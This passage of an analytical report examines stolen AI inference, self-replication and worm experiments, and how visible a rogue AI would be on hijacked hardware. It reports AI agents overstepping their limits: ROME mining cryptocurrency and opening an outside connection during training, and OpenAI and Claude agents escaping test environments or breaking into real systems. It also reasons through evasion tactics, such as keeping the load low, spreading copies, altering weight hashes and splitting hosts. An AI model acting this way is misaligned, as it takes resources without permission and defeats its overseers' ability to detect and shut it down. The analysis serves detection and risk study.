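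Thieves might prefer reselling inference to mining because it appears to bring in more money. Silver.inc offered access at 40–60% below the normal price, so $100 of stolen inference would bring in $40–60. By Sysdig's estimate for Monero, $100 of stolen computing produces about $1.90 in coins. Reselling would therefore earn roughly 20 to 30 times as much for the same cost to the victim, if the thief could find enough customers. Cohen and Fogel don't report how much silver.inc sold.

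The decoys recorded signs that a real owner could also look for, including made-up access keys and a single address trying several kinds of AI software. Pillar's researchers noticed these signs because they had set up the decoys to attract attacks. The overview doesn't identify any owner of a real server who discovered such use, or report how long it lasted.

### Attack tools that use someone else's model

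On 12 June 2026, Sysdig saw someone use an open Ollama server to run an automated hacking tool. Clark (2026) explains in *LLMjacking evolved* that the tool used the model to identify software on a target, choose likely weaknesses and plan the next step. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours. Three more sessions two days later lasted about six and a half hours in total.

Sysdig could read the tool's instructions because the tool sent them to the model with every request. The researchers watched its operator add new stages and rewrite old ones during the first session. All of the tool's targets were on private practice networks. Clark acknowledges that the tool could have a legitimate purpose, though using the server without permission would still be theft. The tool requested at least seven models by name, including three commercial ones that Ollama doesn't offer. An owner who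 kept request records could easily spot requests for models the server had never had.

Clark writes that an ordinary owner would see only "elevated compute and an open port". Sysdig had "visibility into" this server, but Clark doesn't say whether it was a decoy, who owned it or how soon anyone noticed the tool. The 15 hours are therefore the length of the recorded sessions, not the time an owner would take to discover them.

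Zenity Labs recorded three similar cases on its decoy servers in spring 2026. One person sent a 140,000-character prompt with instructions for an automated hacking agent, then directed the agent at a French auction site. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt. Another sent a list of 150 hacking tools for the model to use but didn't name a target. The third sent 18 requests from a programming assistant and accidentally revealed a GitHub username. As in Sysdig's case, the contents of the requests revealed much more than a measurement of processor use could.

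### What decoys can show about real owners

Decoys are useful for measuring how quickly attackers find a server and what they ask it to do, but much less useful for estimating how soon a real owner would notice the misuse. A decoy has no legitimate users, so every request is suspicious, and its operators record everything. A company with 50 employees using the same model would have to separate their requests from the attacker's, and it might not have logged them.

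A decoy may also lack the physical signs of inference, because it can send a prepared reply without running a model. With a real model, those signs would depend on the hardware. The 140,000-character prompt contains about 35,000 tokens, at roughly four characters per token, and a model with 8 billion parameters would need at least 560 trillion calculations to read it. An H200 graphics processor could do that in about 0.6 seconds at its top speed, and the owner might not notice. An ordinary server that managed one trillion calculations per second would take more than nine minutes, during which its owner might be unable to use it.

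Session lengths are unreliable for a similar reason. An attacker may leave early because a decoy's answers are poor, or stay longer than on a real server because nobody complains that the decoy is slow. Blocking dangerous requests, as Zenity did, also cuts sessions short.

Owners who carefully monitor their servers are probably less likely to leave them open, so people who find free models may mostly be using the servers where they are least likely to be caught. Clark goes further and argues that an exposed server is by definition one that its owner isn't watching. That is too strong, since an owner might check the load every day without realising that the server accepts requests from the internet.

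### Installing a model on someone else's hardware

The lack of a public case in which an intruder installed a large model is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Companies don't publish every intrusion, and the investigation of PoeLLM isn't finished. Some intruders, such as those in ShadowRay 2.0, have had suitable hardware. Someone who only wants a model can instead use one of the thousands of open servers that already have one.

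Several research groups have tested whether an AI system can copy itself to another machine. In a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues, a model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the target. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone would take up 64 gigabytes.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave models no such head start in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy its weights there and start a working copy. The largest model that copied itself had 122 billion parameters, with weights of about 119 gigabytes, and ran on two H100 graphics processors. It succeeded in 9 of 47 runs, not counting 77 in which it refused the task. A model with 27 billion parameters needed only one A100 and succeeded in 16 of 48 runs. In a separate test, the smaller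 model spread from one rented machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy.

These copies would be easy to notice on many networks. Each took 30–60 minutes to set up, and moving 119 gigabytes in an hour requires an average speed of 264 megabits per second. Air and colleagues list large transfers, unusual graphics processor use, new model-serving programs and network scanning as signs that a defender could detect. They add that the copies used different transfer methods and settings, which would make them harder to detect.

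They also argue that a model could spread faster than people could respond, citing a median detection time of 10 days from a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. That figure covers all kinds of intrusions, few of which involve moving 119 gigabytes. Kaspersky's detection times for serious incidents in 2025 were much longer, so such figures seem to vary greatly with the incidents a company sees. The experiment didn't test detection, since the servers had no intrusion detection or similar defences. The model also didn't have to find its targets, and Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

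Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. It used a language model that fits on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Infected machines without such a processor sent their requests to an infected machine that had one, so even a small office device could take part. In 15 week-long tests on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines.

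Those tests used a shared pool of graphics processors that the researchers supplied, so the worm didn't have to install its model on the machines it infected. Guan and colleagues tested installation separately, and it worked in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Only five machines on the network were designated as having graphics processors. If the worm relied on a few such machines in a real company, every other infected machine would send its requests to them, and this traffic could be visible in network records even if each machine's load looked normal.

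The study can't show how soon a company would notice the worm, because the researchers gave it no means of hiding and put no active defences on the network. The researchers did have to monitor the worm themselves, and they found that it sometimes rewrote its own code, so they used separate checks as well as its logs to confirm which machines it had infected.

### ROME

The best-known case of an AI agent diverting its own hardware involved cryptocurrency mining. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the team that built the agent, ROME, reports that this happened during reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries a task many times and a program adjusts its weights according to the results. ROME could use software tools and run code on the training machines, but it was supposed to stay inside a restricted environment.

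A firewall managed by Alibaba Cloud reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic consistent with cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as an outside intruder or a badly configured firewall. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with the agent's logs. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred while ROME was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions responsible. In one case, it had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let that computer send commands back through the firewall. The tasks didn't include instructions to open this connection or mine cryptocurrency, and neither was needed to complete them.

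The firewall detected the problem before it appeared in the team's graphs of training progress. The first explanation was wrong, as it was for the technician who blamed a backup job. The team found the right one only because it had kept detailed records of both the traffic and the agent's actions.

The paper states that ROME used graphics processors for mining and increased the team's costs, but its account of the incident doesn't give the size of the increase, the number of processors, the duration or the amount of cryptocurrency mined. It also doesn't name a pool or wallet that outsiders could check, or report how much time passed between the first alert and the discovery that ROME was responsible. The case is good evidence that a network alert can lead investigators to an agent if they have records of its actions, but it can't show how much computing an agent could divert before anyone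 noticed.

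## How far the mining record predicts the visibility of hijacked inference

There is no public case of an intruder keeping a large language model on a victim's machine, so any estimate of how visible that would be depends heavily on evidence from mining. That evidence could support a prediction that owners might quickly notice the model because it needs expensive machines that other people want to use. It could also support a prediction that they might overlook it for months, as many owners have overlooked miners that kept their processors obviously busy.

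### Expensive machines and inattentive owners

In the self-copying tests by Air and colleagues, the largest model to succeed needed two H100 graphics processors, which together rent for $5–8 an hour, or roughly $44,000–70,000 a year. Someone at a company that pays this much probably cares whether the processors are available. Only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable processors. Cybersecurity experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic.

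These objections apply best to the largest models. One of the experts, Watkins, said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos couldn't feasibly copy itself at present because of the resources it needs. But a smaller model in the tests by Air and colleagues copied itself using a single A100 graphics processor, which rents for $1–2 an hour. The worm built by Guan and colleagues also used a model that fits on one graphics processor, and they conclude that such models already make good enough decisions to pose severe security risks.

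Scarce hardware also limits the number of possible hosts more than it exposes an intruder on any one of them. An expensive machine attracts attention only if someone is waiting to use it or compares its load with the work it should be doing. The Ray clusters were powerful and costly, yet the attackers who mined on them may have been active for 14 months. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies. He told Gulf News in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that an AI could end up on outside hardware where "the people who are paying just don't know that you're there".

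OpenAI was slow to notice unwanted activity even by AI agents in its own tests. According to Rzeczpospolita's *AI wymknęła się spod kontroli. Ujawniono szczegóły. W sprawie jest „polski wątek”* (2026), agents in closed research environments got around their restrictions and exchanged messages through outside websites. The tests began in May, but OpenAI didn't grasp the scale of the problem until late July. That month, some of its agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected unusual activity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

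OpenAI's agents were apparently running on computers the company had given them, so the case is only a partial parallel to hijacked inference. But it suggests that the mining record is a poor guide to how visible hijacked inference would be on AI servers, where heavy use is normal and a stolen model would look more like the owner's work than a miner does. The record is a better guide for office computers, where a miner or a model might be the only heavy load.

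### Cases that never reach the record

Published cases leave out many of the shortest infections, because owners who find a miner on the first day often delete it and tell nobody. This makes miners seem to last longer than they do. Published cases also leave out all the infections that nobody has discovered, which can have the opposite effect.

Random inspections have a different bias, because a long infection is more likely to be under way on the day of the inspection. In the earlier example based on Vollgar, 60 infections last one day, 20 last four days and 20 last 14 days, an average of 4.2 days. If the attacker keeps repeating this pattern, the infections that an inspector finds will have an average full length of:

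(60 × 1² + 20 × 4² + 20 × 14²) / 420 ≈ 10.2 days

An inspector who didn't correct for this bias would overestimate the average dwell time by a factor of more than two. Attackers' own logs avoid most of the bias, but no published case of hijacked inference includes logs comparable to Vollgar's.

Undiscovered cases may also make up a larger share of hijacked inference than of mining. Security companies have collected miners' code, file names and pool addresses for more than a decade, whereas an intruder's model could run on the same software that thousands of companies install deliberately. However, a security company would have a strong commercial reason to publish the first confirmed case.

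The lack of public reports of intruders installing models on hijacked machines is some evidence that such cases are uncommon. Suppose intruders had installed models on 100 machines, and each machine had an independent 5% chance of leading to a public report. The chance of no report at all would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. With ten machines it would be about 60%, so the lack of reports would be strong evidence against hundreds of cases but weak evidence against a handful. But the 5% is a guess. At 1%, even 100 machines would have a 37% chance of producing no report.

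### What a model's operator would want from a host

A cryptojacker who loses a machine loses only the coins it would have mined. A rogue AI might lose its only running copy and whatever that copy was working on. It would therefore have more reason to keep the load low, even if it got less done, so that it could stay longer. Most server miners appear to make little effort to limit their load, so the mining record may overstate how easily owners would notice a cautious AI. A criminal who resells stolen inference is closer to a cryptojacker, since more requests bring in more money and another stolen machine can serve the same customers.

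An AI could also protect itself by running several copies, but each copy adds another chance of discovery. Suppose it has ten copies, and each has a 5% chance of being discovered each day. The AI is very unlikely to lose all ten at once, but there is about a 40% chance a day that someone discovers at least one.

An hour of inference may also be worth much more than an hour of mining. A model's operator who would otherwise rent an A100 for $1.50 an hour saves $36 a day by using a stolen one. At Sysdig's ratio of 53 to 1, a miner would earn about 68 cents from the same $36 of computing. To gain $1,000 a day, the model's operator would need 28 hosts and the miner about 1,470.

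Sysdig measured ordinary processors, so the difference could be smaller on graphics processors. The 28 hosts would be enough only if the operator had useful work for them around the clock. But even an operator who used them a tenth of the time would need only 280, and defenders have fewer chances to detect an operation that runs on fewer machines.

An AI that earned enough money might not need stolen machines. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, supposes that a graphics processor costs $1 an hour to rent. An AI that could reliably earn that much could pay for itself and use any surplus to pay for more copies. The machines' owners would have no intruder to notice, because the AI would be a paying customer. One commenter replied that competition between companies selling AI services would push their prices down to the cost of the computing.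 In that case, an AI on rented machines would struggle to survive, but one on stolen machines could still make money because it would pay nothing for them.

### How many hosts an operator has to keep capturing

Whatever its purpose, an operation that loses hosts has to replace them. If it captures hosts at a constant rate, the number it holds rises until it loses as many each day as it captures. From then on:

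hosts held = hosts captured per day × mean dwell time in days

To maintain 1,000 hosts at a time, keeping each for an average of 14 days, an operator has to capture about 71 new ones a day. The table gives the daily number for other dwell times, and for the 28 hosts in the previous example.

| Mean dwell time | New hosts per day to hold 1,000 | New hosts per day to hold 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 500 | 14 |
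| 14 days | 71 | 2 |
| 46 days | 22 | 0.6 |
| 90 days | 11 | 0.3 |
| 1 year | 3 | 0.08 |

The formula requires the mean dwell time, but security companies often publish the median. In the example based on Vollgar, the median is one day and the mean is 4.2 days. Someone who used the median would calculate that holding 1,000 hosts takes 1,000 captures a day, when 238 would be enough.

Capturing hosts may expose an operation more than using them does. In tests by Air and colleagues, the smaller model succeeded in one attempt in three against deliberately easy targets. Suppose it did equally well on real servers with suitable graphics processors, but only one server in 100 had them. To capture 71 hosts a day, it would have to probe about 21,000 servers a day, some of which could be decoys. Keeping the load on captured machines low wouldn't hide the probing. An operator who already knew which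 servers were suitable would need far fewer probes.

If hijacked hosts capture new ones themselves, dwell time can decide whether the population survives. Suppose each host captures another every ten days on average. With a mean dwell time of 14 days, each host captures 1.4 others before its owner removes the intruder's copy, and the population grows until suitable targets run short. If owners cut the dwell time to seven days, each host captures only 0.7 others, and the population shrinks and eventually dies out without owners having to find every copy at once.

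### The dispute over rogue replication

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, introduced rogue replication as a distinct threat in 2024, according to Air and colleagues. It defined the threat as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* compares a self-copying AI to an endemic virus. It predicts that the number of copies will level off, but argues that an AI able to adapt would need to survive in only one place to spread again. It could also hibernate on private computers. A dormant copy would produce none of the load or traffic that exposes miners, though its weights would still take up disk space. To rebuild the population, however, it would have to become active again and capture new hosts faster than owners reclaimed them.

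A commenter on the essay called this "just not a very compelling threat model" because these AIs would operate at the fringes of society and constantly have to resist people's efforts to find and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' systems with far less computing power. Once they spent large sums, they would also have to fool the police. By this argument, an AI becomes easier to detect as it does more, because it needs more machines, payments and contact with people who might report it.

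Another commenter doubted that people would respond so firmly, and put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at about 60%. That commenter also thought a self-copying AI could end up with more computing power than the AI companies if it was good at hacking. The objection about detection is more convincing for an AI that tries to compete with those companies than for one that keeps a few copies on neglected machines. The smaller operation would be harder to notice but could do much less.

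Later assessments describe AI systems' growing ability to self-replicate, but no confirmed escape. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute measured a rise in self-replication capability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) says AI systems have already broken out of test environments and into other computers, but calls full escape hypothetical.

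Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet "with a persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked machines. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told Gulf News that OpenAI's agents had only done what their training rewarded, in test environments with extremely lax security.

Amodei's prediction concerns control and damage more than concealment. Suppose a botnet held 10 million machines and owners removed it from each after an average of 14 days. To stay that size, it would need to take over about 714,000 new machines a day. Many people would notice, but the botnet could persist as long as it kept up that rate.

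### From one host to the whole population

An owner who deletes an unfamiliar program frees one machine, but an investigator who examines the program first may learn which addresses it contacts, how it got in and what files it leaves, then look for the same signs on other machines. A group of hijacked machines can therefore be much easier to find than the average machine in it, if the machines have something in common that someone can search for.

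Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Symantec captured an attack agent's full instructions that summer, using a single decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The instructions included about 74 tools, and a separate request contained a script for installing and hiding a Monero miner. The agent uses hijacked models to plan its attacks and mines on other victims' machines. Investigators who found one of its miners might be able to trace it back to the models, even if the models' owners had noticed nothing. People built the agent, so it isn't a rogue AI, and the decoy couldn't show how many real machines the agent had reached.

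One company's disclosure can also prompt another to search. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (McKerchar) dates the earliest to April 2026. Anthropic found the incidents by reading its transcripts, but the owner of a hijacked server wouldn't have transcripts from an intruder's model.

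Even a broad search can leave the total unknown. Andrew Yoon of the organisation CivAI counted 18 websites that OpenAI's agents had used without permission, while Sydney Von Arx's team confirmed 23. Von Arx said nobody knew how many there really were, as Rzeczpospolita reported. Ecologists estimate animal populations by comparing two independent counts, and investigators could do the same:

estimated total = first count × second count / number found in both

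If 15 sites were on both lists, the estimate would be 18 × 23 / 15, or about 28. If only nine were on both, it would be 46. The true total could be higher than either estimate, because both teams would tend to find the most conspicuous sites.

Hijacked models might be recognizable by their weights, which are identical in exact copies. A cloud provider could hash the weights and, if it had permission, search its customers' disks for a match. A match would be strong evidence if the model's developer had never released it. For a freely available model, the search would also flag every customer who had downloaded it legitimately. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* suggests that an AI could retrain itself slightly to change the hash. An operator could also divide its hosts into groups with separate accounts and addresses, so that finding one group wouldn't reveal the others.

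If such searches failed, the remaining options would be much worse. Vermeer assessed extreme responses to a catastrophic loss of control over AI and found significant limitations and risks in each. Detonating a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere might damage the computers with an electromagnetic pulse, but the effect is highly uncertain, and the detonation could also damage critical infrastructure and lead to nuclear escalation. Shutting down the internet would be very difficult, both technically and practically, and wouldn't stop a copy already running on local hardware.
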